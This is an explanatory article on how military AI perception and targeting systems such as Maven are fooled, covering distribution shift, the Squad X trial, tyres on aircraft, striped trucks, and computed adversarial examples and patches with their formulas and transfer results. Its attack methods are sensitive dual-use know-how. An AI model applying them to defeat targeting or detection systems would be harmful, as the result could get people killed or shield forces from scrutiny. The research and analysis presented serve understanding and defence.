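# Deceiving Military AI: How Learned Perception and Planning Systems Are Fooled, Tested and Protected

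## How armed forces use AI to see and plan, and what deception means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find objects in sensor data and to propose what to do about them. A learned perception system is a model trained on examples to detect, classify or track objects in video, radar returns or radio signals. A decision-support system is software that ranks targets, assesses a situation or proposes actions to a commander. An opponent can try to fool both by hiding from the sensors, giving them something false to record, or acting in ways that lead the planning software to recommend a bad plan. Military deception is much older than this software, and most of its vocabulary comes from wars between human staffs.

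The best-documented system in current use is the American Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon started that project in 2017 to run image recognition on drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. The data company Palantir builds the software. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told a conference that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war against Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO bought its own version in 2025.

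Ukrainian attack drones carry a small recognition module. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the video feed, the module locks on to it, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, even if jamming (drowning the radio link in noise) has cut the pilot off. The pilot chooses the target but cannot reverse that choice once the link is lost.

### Training and confidence scores

Engineers train a classifier on labelled examples, such as images in which people have marked the tanks and trucks. Maven's vision models learned from millions of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The model turns an image's pixels into one raw score for each class it knows. After each batch of images, a training program measures how far the scores were from the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have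 reduced the error. Training stops when the errors stop shrinking on images that the engineers held back. The model learns to recognise tanks from whatever patterns separated them from everything else in the training images, not from a written description, and those patterns may include the mud around the tanks.

A confidence score is a rescaled raw score. In a common design, the software raises the constant *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total, so that the confidence scores add up to one. Raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the model reports a tank with 84% confidence. These scores only compare the classes the model has been given, so even when the object is a plywood tank, the scores for tank, truck and bus still add up to 100%. A score of 84% does not mean "right 84 times in 100" unless someone has checked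 the scores against known results, in conditions like those of use.

Operators usually set a threshold, and the software shows only detections that score above it. A false negative is a real object that the system misses, and a false positive is a report of an object that is absent or misidentified. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, which can outnumber correct detections when targets are rare. Suppose 20 missile launchers stand among 10,000 ordinary trucks, and a model catches 95% of the launchers but mislabels 1% of the trucks as launchers. It flags 19 launchers and 100 trucks, so about five in six alarms are false even without decoys. Maven's early record in Somalia was similar. Its detections were wrong more than half the time, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina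 Manson's history of the project.

### From sensor to strike

A command post is a good example of a target because it has to transmit. *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025) describes how the regiment that plays the enemy at the US Army's National Training Center hunts for one, using methods modeled on Russian and Chinese doctrine. Radio receivers locate the emissions, a drone flies over to confirm, and a targeting cell passes the position to the artillery. Systems like Maven automate much of the process between detecting the emissions and firing.

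First, the sensors collect evidence. Receivers pick up voice radio and the faint, constant position updates from the vehicles' tracking equipment, while the drone's cameras record tents, antennas and a warm generator. A defender can spoof the receivers, meaning send them false signals that pass as real, by transmitting the same kind of traffic from an empty site, and can put tents and a heat source there to fool the cameras.

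Next, a detection model marks the parts of the image that may hold something of interest. Maven shows these in yellow boxes and outlines friendly forces and no-strike areas in blue. The model can err by boxing an area with nothing of value or by failing to box something that matters. A missing box is harder to correct because an analyst who works from the boxes has no prompt to look at that spot.

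Classification attaches a label to the box. The label may be wrong even when the detection is correct. Dolan advises real command posts to induce this error by shrinking and using vehicles that do not belong with a headquarters, so that the site passes for something else. Maven users can review and correct the labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

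Sensor fusion then combines the radio fix, the drone's detection and any other reports into one track, a single object with a position and a history. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Fusion exposes crude decoys, since a headquarters with tents but no radio traffic looks odd. But if the deceiver supplies both the tents and the traffic, they seem to corroborate each other. American doctrine calls this Jones' dilemma, after the British scientific intelligence officer R. V. Jones. An opponent with more channels of information is harder to deceive, but the false picture becomes more convincing with each channel the deceiver controls.

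The track now enters the decision-support system, which compares it with stored information about the place and helps decide whether it belongs on a target list. Outdated or false records can cause errors at this stage. In the war against Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed nearly 200 civilians. According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, as summarised in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, intelligence maps failed to show that a former military building had long since become a school, and the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The error involved no deliberate deception, but a planted false record would have passed through the system in the same way.

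Once the software has identified a target, it helps develop courses of action, which are candidate plans for a commander. Maven has a recommender that proposes which aircraft or battery should strike and lets the user compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. A former chief technology officer of the programme told Manson that language models now help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and that they can process thousands of detections and look for patterns across time. Jacob Simpson, writing in 2020 in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, described a planned architecture with a separate model for each type of data, another to fuse their outputs, and more to predict the enemy's actions and recommend a response. He noted that an inaccuracy at one stage carries into every later one. The final recommendation can therefore be reasonable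 given its inputs but wrong for the actual situation.

The last step is human approval. In the CSIS account, people validate the labels, select the target, choose the weapon and order the strike. Palantir says people always control the designation and approval of targets, according to Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London wrote in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that it was unclear how closely people supervised each step in Iran.

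Speed may weaken human approval as a check. *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, in Truthdig, quoted a Maven demonstration in which three mouse clicks moved a detection into the targeting workflow. The head of the US agency for geospatial intelligence said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. One officer in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." People tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is called automation bias. The final approval may therefore do little to stop a deception, particularly where the approving officer sees only what the earlier steps have put on the screen.

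### What counts as deception

The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) defines military deception as actions that deliberately mislead enemy decision-makers so that they act, or fail to act, in ways that help the friendly mission. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, defines it as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". The study separates three aims: to shape the target's beliefs, to influence its actions through those beliefs, and to gain something from those actions. Daniel and Herbig held that the gain is the proper measure of success, though people often call a deception successful once the target believes it.

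Their standard is hard for evidence about AI to meet. A machine's "belief" can only mean the label, track or estimate it outputs. An experiment in which a classifier labels a tank as a bus achieves only the first of the three aims. It does not show whether a commander would then have acted differently, or whether the tank's owner would have benefited.

Deception can hide what is real or show what is false. Psychologists call these dissimulation and simulation, as in the National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991). Daniel and Herbig put hiding at the core, because every deceiver has some truth to protect. Against a learned perception system, hiding aims at a false negative and showing at a false positive. A disguise does both. If a headquarters passes for a supply point, the system misses the headquarters and detects a supply point that isn't there. Forces in the field usually combine hiding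 and showing as well. Dolan's dummy command post transmits while the real one, a few kilometres away, keeps its radios quiet.

Daniel and Herbig also distinguished deceptions by how they affect the target's uncertainty. Ambiguity-increasing (A-type) deception presents several plausible threats, so that the opponent delays or spreads its forces thin. Plan Bodyguard, which covered the Normandy landings of 1944, included false threats to Scandinavia, southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, and helped keep German divisions in Norway and the Balkans. Misleading (M-type) deception reduces ambiguity by making one wrong alternative attractive. Before Germany attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, it passed off its build-up on the border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. Stalin, whom the historian Barton Whaley described as "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong", expected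 an ultimatum before any attack, but none came.

Few deceptions purely mislead or purely confuse. Prudent commanders keep some resources back for other contingencies, and a plan meant to mislead often only confuses. Daniel and Herbig therefore treated misleading and confusing as ends of a scale. They placed Fortitude South, the fiction that the main Allied landing would come at Calais, about three-quarters of the way towards misleading. It kept strong German forces around Calais for six weeks after the real landing.

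The distinction between deception that creates ambiguity and deception that misleads applies imperfectly to software. A staff in doubt can wait and ask for another reconnaissance flight. A classifier that divides its score between tank and truck cannot do so unless engineers have built in that option, and if its top score falls below the threshold, the object disappears from the screen. Ambiguity that would delay a human staff can therefore cause an automated system to miss the target. Misleading deception corresponds to a high score for the wrong class, which gives the people further along the chain no reason to hesitate.

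### Magruder's principle and reflexive control

Magruder's principle holds that it is easier to strengthen a belief the target already has than to change it. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War, who slowed a much larger Union army outside Richmond by encouraging its commander, George McClellan, to keep believing he was outnumbered. The Calais story worked for the same reason. The Allies knew from reconnaissance and intercepts that Hitler already expected them there. Heuer, in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, found that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already presumes, because people fit conflicting information into the picture they have. A warning helps little, since even a victim who suspects deception tends to favour the first hypothesis, as Heuer argued in his essay for the 1980 volume.

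Training data plays a role in a model similar to that of preconceptions in a person. Simpson observed that nobody has real data from a future war, so developers must simulate much of it, and they base the simulations on intelligence assessments of the enemy. A staff's mistaken expectations can therefore end up in the software it later consults for a second opinion. This argument rests on how such systems are built; Simpson gave no example of this happening.

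Reflexive control is a Soviet idea from the 1960s and 1970s that remains part of Russian practice. The deceiver feeds an opponent selected information so that the opponent's own reasoning leads to the decision the deceiver wants. Besides creating a false belief, the deceiver must know how the opponent gets from belief to action. In Dolan's plan for the dummy command post, for example, the defenders guard the empty site with air defences and patrols. An enemy who cannot get a drone or a scout close enough to confirm what is there infers from the protection that the site is valuable, and shells it anyway. Radar then traces the shells back to the guns.

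A veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, who now runs a company that makes decoys, described a smaller case in War on the Rocks in 2026. In January 2025 his command post did not know who held a trench. He pretended to be inside it and radioed for help on a channel the Russians were monitoring. Two minutes later a Ukrainian drone filmed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check. The command post learned who held the trench from this predictable reaction to the lie.

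Everyone fooled in these examples was human, and doctrine still mostly assumes that the target is a person. In the US Army manual, the enemy's sensors are normally a conduit that carries the false story to the person who decides. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) widens the target to the human mind, the machines it relies on, or both. The Pokrovsk veteran went further and argued that the target now includes the entire automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, though he said that the effect on classifiers was his proposal and that he had not observed it. The older view fits Maven fairly well as long as someone reads the screen before giving approval, but it poorly fits a drone that has lost its radio link, because no person is left to make the decision.

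### The Chinese concept of "counter-AI" operations

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army, writes about the opponent's AI as a target in its own right. In May 2025, its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, divided "counter-AI" operations into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and recommended hitting all three at once. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* reported the concept in English.

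Attacks on data change what the opponent's models take in. They include junk and corrupted examples, as well as coatings and emitters that make a vehicle imitate another type's radar, heat and visual signature, and even its engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in the models, using inputs crafted to cause errors or fruitless searches. Hard attacks on computing power use missiles and cyberattacks against data centres and links, while soft attacks flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to tie up scarce processors with useless data. Hard attacks fall outside Daniel and Herbig's definition of deception, because destroying a data centre doesn't give anyone a false belief. Chinese planners group them with the other attacks because they serve the same purpose of making an opponent's AI useless.

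Articles in a military newspaper are good evidence that officers are thinking about a problem, but weaker evidence that their units can solve it. There are some signs that Chinese forces are training in deception. An air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills in August 2023, and decoy guns misled AI-assisted targeting in an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground. Chinese firms also sell much of the equipment that the data attacks require, including camouflage that works against radar, infrared and visual sensors at once, and full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts.

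## Looking unlike the training data

A learned perception system works best on inputs that resemble its training examples. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Shifts happen by accident when snow falls or a unit fits a new camera. A deceiver can also cause one on purpose by giving an object an appearance or a way of moving that the training examples lacked. The deceiver only has to guess what the training data left out, and needs neither access to the model nor the calculations researchers use to design patterns that fool a particular classifier.

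*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a semantic shift, the new data contain classes that the model never learned, such as a new type of launcher. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. If *x* is an image and *y* its correct label, the mix of images P(*x*) changes while P(*y*|*x*), the chance of each label given the image, does not. Painting zebra stripes on a truck causes a covariate shift because the sight of it has changed but it is still a truck. The model only approximates the link between images and labels, and that approximation is reliable only where the model had training examples.

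### Wrong and confident at once

A model may learn a shortcut that works only on the training images. A 2022 U.S. Naval Institute article gave the example of a ship classifier that learns that warships are grey and container ships are black, blue or green. Such a classifier could mistake a repainted destroyer for a container ship.

An example with invented numbers shows how the model can be confident and wrong. Suppose it uses two cues, hull colour and shape, and counts each as +1 if it points to a warship and −1 if it points to a container ship. Training has given colour a weight of 3 and shape a weight of 1. A grey destroyer scores 3 + 1 = 4, which the logistic function converts to 98% confidence in "warship". The same destroyer painted blue scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the model classifies it as a container ship with 88% confidence. Training would not have corrected the weights, because colour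 and shape always agreed in the training data. The confidence score only compares the two classes, so it doesn't reflect the absence of blue destroyers from the training set.

The US Air Force ran into this problem in a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, disclosed in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target recogniser had learned from one sensor's slanted views of a single surface-to-surface missile. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The recogniser was right about 25% of the time, but its reported confidence was 90%.

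Nobody was trying to deceive the program, and Simpson blamed its training data for the failure. His figures were approximations he gave aloud. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we cannot tell from the test which change caused the failure. The test is good evidence that a model can fail badly without any sign of uncertainty, but weaker evidence of what an enemy could achieve, because an enemy cannot choose the sensor or the angle.

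An enemy has some influence over the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, traced this kind of brittleness (a sharp fall in performance after a modest change in conditions) to training sets with too much of one view and too little of the others. An air force cannot send out a crew to film more Chinese or Russian missile launchers, the way a carmaker can film more pedestrians, because the launchers' owners decide how often they appear in the open and how they are painted.

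### The Squad X trial

The best-known deliberate case comes from Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that gave infantry squads sensors and robots to warn them of people approaching. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, described it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retold the story. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to teach it what people look like. On the seventh day the engineers turned the exercise into a game, which any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected.

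Eight Marines tried to avoid detection by the system, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more crept up under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, a DARPA official, recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time." Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. The system had learned to recognise walking people, and none of these Marines looked like a person walking.

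The somersaulting pair stayed in plain view and changed only how they moved, so a human sentry would have spotted them at once. The pair under the box covered the features the detector relied on, but a box moving across open ground with giggling coming from inside would also have alarmed a sentry. Only the fir tree resembles ordinary camouflage. The Squad X detector failed to report anyone, whereas the Air Force program gave confident wrong answers.

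The Marines did not need to know how the algorithm worked, but they also had an advantage that an enemy would lack, because they had supplied the training data and knew exactly what was in it. The result came from a single game against an experimental system with six days of data. Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not indicate what AI could do by 2023, but he expected the underlying difficulty to last, since people trying to avoid detection will keep inventing methods that the engineers did not film.

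### Tyres on aircraft

Russian air bases began using a wartime version of the same trick in 2023. Satellite images from that August show a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, some 300 miles from Ukraine, with car tyres laid across its wings and fuselage. Tyres were later placed on Tu-160 bombers and Su-34 strike aircraft too. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the likeliest purpose was to defeat missiles that compare the view ahead with target images loaded before launch. Ukraine had begun to receive and build missiles with infrared imaging seekers at about that time. Such a seeker need not contain a learned model, but it too relies on stored images of its target, and the tyres make the aircraft look different from those images.

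The main testimony that tyres work comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. According to the transcript of CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she said that "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane from above once tyres cover its wings. The War Zone took this as confirmation of the Russian motive, but Moore did not mention Russia in that passage. She called the case a "classic unclassified example" and gave no figures.

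Combat has not settled the matter either. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled drones into Russia and, by its own count, struck 41 aircraft. *Operation Spiderweb*, an account of the raid, describes a Tu-95 burning with tyres laid on top of it. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* reported that human operators flew the drones, with AI taking over when the signal dropped. If a person was steering the drone that hit this bomber, its loss doesn't show how well tyres confuse software.

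### Striped trucks

Photographs from late May 2026 showed Russian Ural and KamAZ army trucks covered in high-contrast stripes, including on their wheels and tyres. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns, broadly straight zebra stripes and swirling leaf shapes. Ukraine was then attacking supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the American-made Hornet drone. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian report based largely on The Telegraph.

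According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the Hornet's software may flag an object, the operator reportedly selects it, and the drone then flies in to strike. One person could therefore oversee several drones at once. Newdick thought the paint was probably meant for the search phase, before anyone has selected a target. An operator watching several feeds depends on the flags and may never look closely at a truck the software hasn't flagged.

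The truck can avoid being flagged by looking less like a truck, even if it looks no more like anything else. Suppose a classifier gives an ordinary truck raw scores of 4 for truck, 2 for bus and 1 for background, which convert to 84% confidence in "truck". If stripes cut the truck score to 2.5 and leave the others unchanged, confidence drops to 55%. "Truck" is still the top answer, but a system with a 60% threshold won't show it on the screen.

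Two engineers who spoke to RFE/RL thought the idea sound. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said that the cues a detector relies on in this war could include forest green and the "Z" painted on Russian vehicles. He said that stripes missing from its training data would "certainly" affect it. He also said that armed forces want narrow detectors, so that a model trained on military buses does not label school buses as military. Civilian and military traffic share the roads that Ukraine attacks, so this narrowness helps protect civilians, but it also makes it easier for a military vehicle with unusual paint to escape detection.

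The paint has an obvious weakness against thermal cameras, which Ukrainian drones reportedly combine with daylight ones. A thermal camera picks up the engine's heat whatever the pattern on the bodywork. Branka Marijan of the Canadian research group Project Ploughshares made this point in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute was more cautious in the same article, saying that the outcome would depend on how the drones combine the two kinds of camera and whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature.

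The stripes' other weakness is that they make a truck far more conspicuous to a human operator than a plain one on a green or brown landscape. People still fly most combat drones by remote control, according to an Economist article that Infobae republished in Spanish in 2026. The stripes therefore help only where software does the searching, and they increase the danger wherever a person is watching.

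Retraining would shorten the paint's useful life. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the classifier would need thousands of images of striped vehicles, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again." Newdick noted that engineers could teach drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warned that a model trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian van. The change from zebra stripes to swirls may mean that the cycle had already begun, or only that different people painted the vehicles in different units.

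Neither side has published data on whether the stripes save trucks. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that both sides were adapting but declined to give specifics. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that his crews would hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos", as UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reported. He had an interest in saying so and gave no figures. One of the Russian military bloggers who publicised the paint also doubted that it would affect modern algorithms. In November the Ukrainian agency UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) described continued pressure on the supply roads, so the stripes had not ended the threat, though they may have saved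 some trucks.

Unusual paint has spread to other equipment. The Economist reported dazzle patterns on some Russian drones, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptors. In August a Russian cargo ship with a geometric paint scheme appeared in Istanbul, according to UNIAN's *Росія почала наносити на судна "безглуздий" деформуючий камуфляж (фото)*. The spread of such paint is poor evidence that it works, because paint costs so little compared with a truck or a ship that a commander might reasonably order it for a small chance of benefit. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with AI. TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* quoted a Ukrainian official who had noticed army trucks changing from blue to orange and said the Russians might simply have run out of blue paint.

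### The record of painted ships

The stripes take their nickname, dazzle, from the geometric patterns that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Wilkinson wanted submarine commanders to misjudge a ship's course and distance, and so aim their torpedoes badly. He did not expect the patterns to hide the ship or make it pass for something else. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express argued, as UNIAN reported, that such patterns only ever made sense for large ships at long range. That is a fair objection to the historical analogy, but not to the argument about training data, which has nothing to do with aiming.

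The ship record is still useful for showing how hard it is to measure the effect of paint. Fast Company (2026) summarised the British Admiralty's 1918 analysis:

| British ships | Dazzle-painted | Unpainted |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings in which the ship was attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Torpedoed ships hit amidships | 41% | 52% |

Submarines attacked painted ships about 30% more often per sailing, which suggests that the paint made them easier to notice or that they sailed on more dangerous routes. Once hit, painted ships survived more often and took fewer torpedoes in the middle, where a commander would normally aim. This fits Wilkinson's theory, but the figures exclude torpedoes that missed altogether, and most of the benefit would be in those misses if dazzle worked as he intended.

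American figures look much better for the paint, but they mean little without the number of ships in each group. Between March and November 1918, submarines sank 78 unpainted American merchant ships of more than 2,500 tons and only 18 painted ones. If four in five ships at sea were unpainted, we would expect roughly these losses even if the paint had no effect.

A fair test of the Russian stripes would have to count the journeys and losses of striped and plain trucks on the same roads, and record whether software or a person found each target. The Admiralty had complete records of its sailings and still could not settle the question.

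### Larger and more general models

Squad X and the Air Force recogniser were small systems with narrow training data. Many vision models of 2025 and 2026 were trained on enormous collections of web images, which contain far more odd angles, bad weather and strange paint. A deceiver needs a more unusual appearance to fall outside the training data of such a model.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this improvement is real. Recent models do well on ImageNet-C, an older test that adds blur, noise and similar damage to ordinary photographs. But web collections are full of blurred and noisy photographs, so a high score may only mean that the model was trained on similar images. The team therefore created six distortions too artificial to be common online. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs, and another breaks it into bent vertical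 lines. Across 58 models, average accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C, and scores varied more between models.

Nineteen people also viewed the distorted pictures in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best of them. This weakens the common assumption that a person will see through whatever confuses a machine. The assumption may still hold for striped trucks, because the people had 2.5 seconds per picture and the distortions damaged the whole scene, whereas a striped truck still sits on a road among other trucks.

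Models that handle both images and text also have this weakness. Lin and colleagues built about 40,000 yes-or-no questions around common objects in unusual forms or out-of-place settings, and ten leading models all did worse on them than on ordinary images. Part of that drop arose because the team selected images that other models had already scored poorly. But images that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, which matters to a deceiver because armed forces do not publish which model they use.

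*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch defence laboratory TNO, measured how camouflage affects GroundingDINO, a detector already trained on several large general collections. The team trained it further on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on real photographs of seven of those types, with and without camouflage. Mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both correct labels and well-fitted boxes, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones, despite the detector's broad earlier training.

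Training on altered images recovered some of the loss. When image-editing software added artificial camouflage to a quarter of the training images, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, with no loss on bare ones. Even pasting black bars over the vehicles raised it to 62.6, apparently because the detector learned to recognize partly hidden objects. An armed force might therefore be able to retrain its drones against stripes without first photographing thousands of striped trucks.

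The type of camouflage also mattered. Before the extra training, the detector scored 54.1 on vehicles covered in foliage and 60.4 on those under netting, but 75.4 on those with multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface and leaves the outline mostly intact. Stein and colleagues concluded that hiding a vehicle's shape impairs detection more than changing its texture. Stripes change only the surface, though their hard edges may confuse a detector in ways that a duller covering would not. The photographs were also close-ups from ground level, and the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, which is a different task from finding a truck from the air. Even so, the results suggest that a Russian driver would do better to cover the truck in branches, which would also make it harder for a human pilot to find.

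## Patterns computed to fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by calculation to make a particular model, or models like it, err. A driver who paints stripes on a truck is guessing that the training data lacked striped trucks, whereas an attacker who computes a pattern uses a model's parameters to find and make changes to the picture that lower the model's score for "truck". The altered picture can still look ordinary to a person. In a well-known 2018 demonstration, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made image software label it a rifle.

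Computing a pattern takes more skill than painting stripes and requires a model to compute it with. The extra effort is worthwhile only if the computed pattern works better than an arbitrary one of the same size, so the most informative experiments test both.

### Following the gradient

Whereas training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, an attack leaves those numbers alone and adjusts the image to increase the error. Let *x* be the image, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The loss *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. A picture of a tank then gives a loss of 0.17 if the model is 84% confident in "tank", and 2.3 if it is only 10% confident. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

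maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*.

The limit ε keeps each change small enough for the picture to look the same to a person. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues introduced in 2014, finds an approximate answer in one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*).

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives, for each pixel value, how quickly the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. The attacker raises the value by ε if this rate is positive and lowers it by ε if the rate is negative. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

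An example with invented numbers shows why such small changes matter. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier scores "tank" 2 points above "truck", and a full unit of change in any one value would move that gap by 0.05, up or down. If the attacker shifts every value by 0.03 in whichever direction reduces the gap, it falls by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 4.6, and the classifier answers "truck". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the gap by less than 0.1, which is why ordinary camera noise seldom causes the same errors. Real networks don't add up their inputs this simply, but over small changes they come close enough for the one-step method to work.

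### Patches that survive printing

To change every pixel, an attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the model. An attacker with that access could do plenty of other damage, and *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that cyberattacks on an AI system are then often more practical than mathematical ones. On a battlefield, the attacker usually has to change the object itself and let the camera record the result.

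A patch attack therefore drops the limit on how much each pixel may change and confines the change to an area that the attacker can print or paint. The pattern *P* has to work at angles and distances, and in light, that the attacker cannot choose. The attacker's program pastes it into many images *x*, each time with a random transformation *t* that resizes, turns, brightens or dims it, and searches for the pattern that does best on average:

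minimise over *P* the average of *S*(*x*, *t*(*P*)),

where *S* is the detector's highest score for the presence of an object. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used it against software that finds cars in pictures taken from above. They added one penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and another for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Simulated rain, snow and fog did not improve the patches, even in tests that included the same simulated weather.

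### What the attacker has to know

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, concluded that computed patterns for hiding objects pose less risk to US forces than academic papers imply. They argued that attackers would need too much knowledge of the model and could often hide by simpler means. The patterns also lose their effect at realistic distances, and video gives the searcher many chances to detect the object. The team expected that combining several kinds of sensor would expose most of the objects that were still hidden.

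Their first experiment measured the value of knowledge. In a full-knowledge or "white-box" attack, the attacker has an exact copy of the target model. In a no-knowledge or "black-box" attack, the attacker has to train a stand-in and hope that patterns computed on it also fool the target. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. It labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying what the attacker knew:

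| Attacker's knowledge | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the internal numbers | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%. Secrecy helped the defender very little, since the attacker with no knowledge removed 55 of the 65 percentage points of accuracy that the attacker with full knowledge removed. The team suspected that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the attacker's stand-in model closely resembled the target. When they blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. They also tried splitting the defender's data among three models, so that a fresh one could replace a stolen one. Each model then had less data to learn from, and the no-knowledge attack cut its accuracy to between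 10% and 12%.

Attacks often transfer from one model to another because models that learn the same task from similar images tend to rely on similar cues. But a pattern may also exploit a quirk of the model it was computed on, and that part of its effect does not transfer. Attackers can reduce this loss by computing the pattern against several models at once, which favours weaknesses that the models share.

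Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, tested a coat designed to hide its wearer from detectors that use thermal cameras. The team put 36 squares of insulating material inside the coat, which appear as cold patches in thermal images, and computed the best arrangement. A coat designed on the detector YOLOv9 alone hid its wearer from another detector, DINO, in 19% of photographs. A coat designed on three detectors together did so in 57%. One of the three was a close relative of DINO, which may explain part of the gain, but success against YOLOv8 also rose, from 50% to 68%.

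How well a pattern computed on one detector will fool another remains hard to predict. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study from China's National University of Defense Technology, computed infrared patches on the detector YOLOv5. In digital tests, the patches hid people from YOLOv5 81% of the time and from another detector, RetinaNet, 86% of the time, but from the newer YOLOv8 only 24% of the time. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) designed camouflage clothing on the detector Faster R-CNN. The clothing succeeded in 96% of digital tests against a direct descendant of Faster R-CNN and in 40% against the less closely related YOLOv3.

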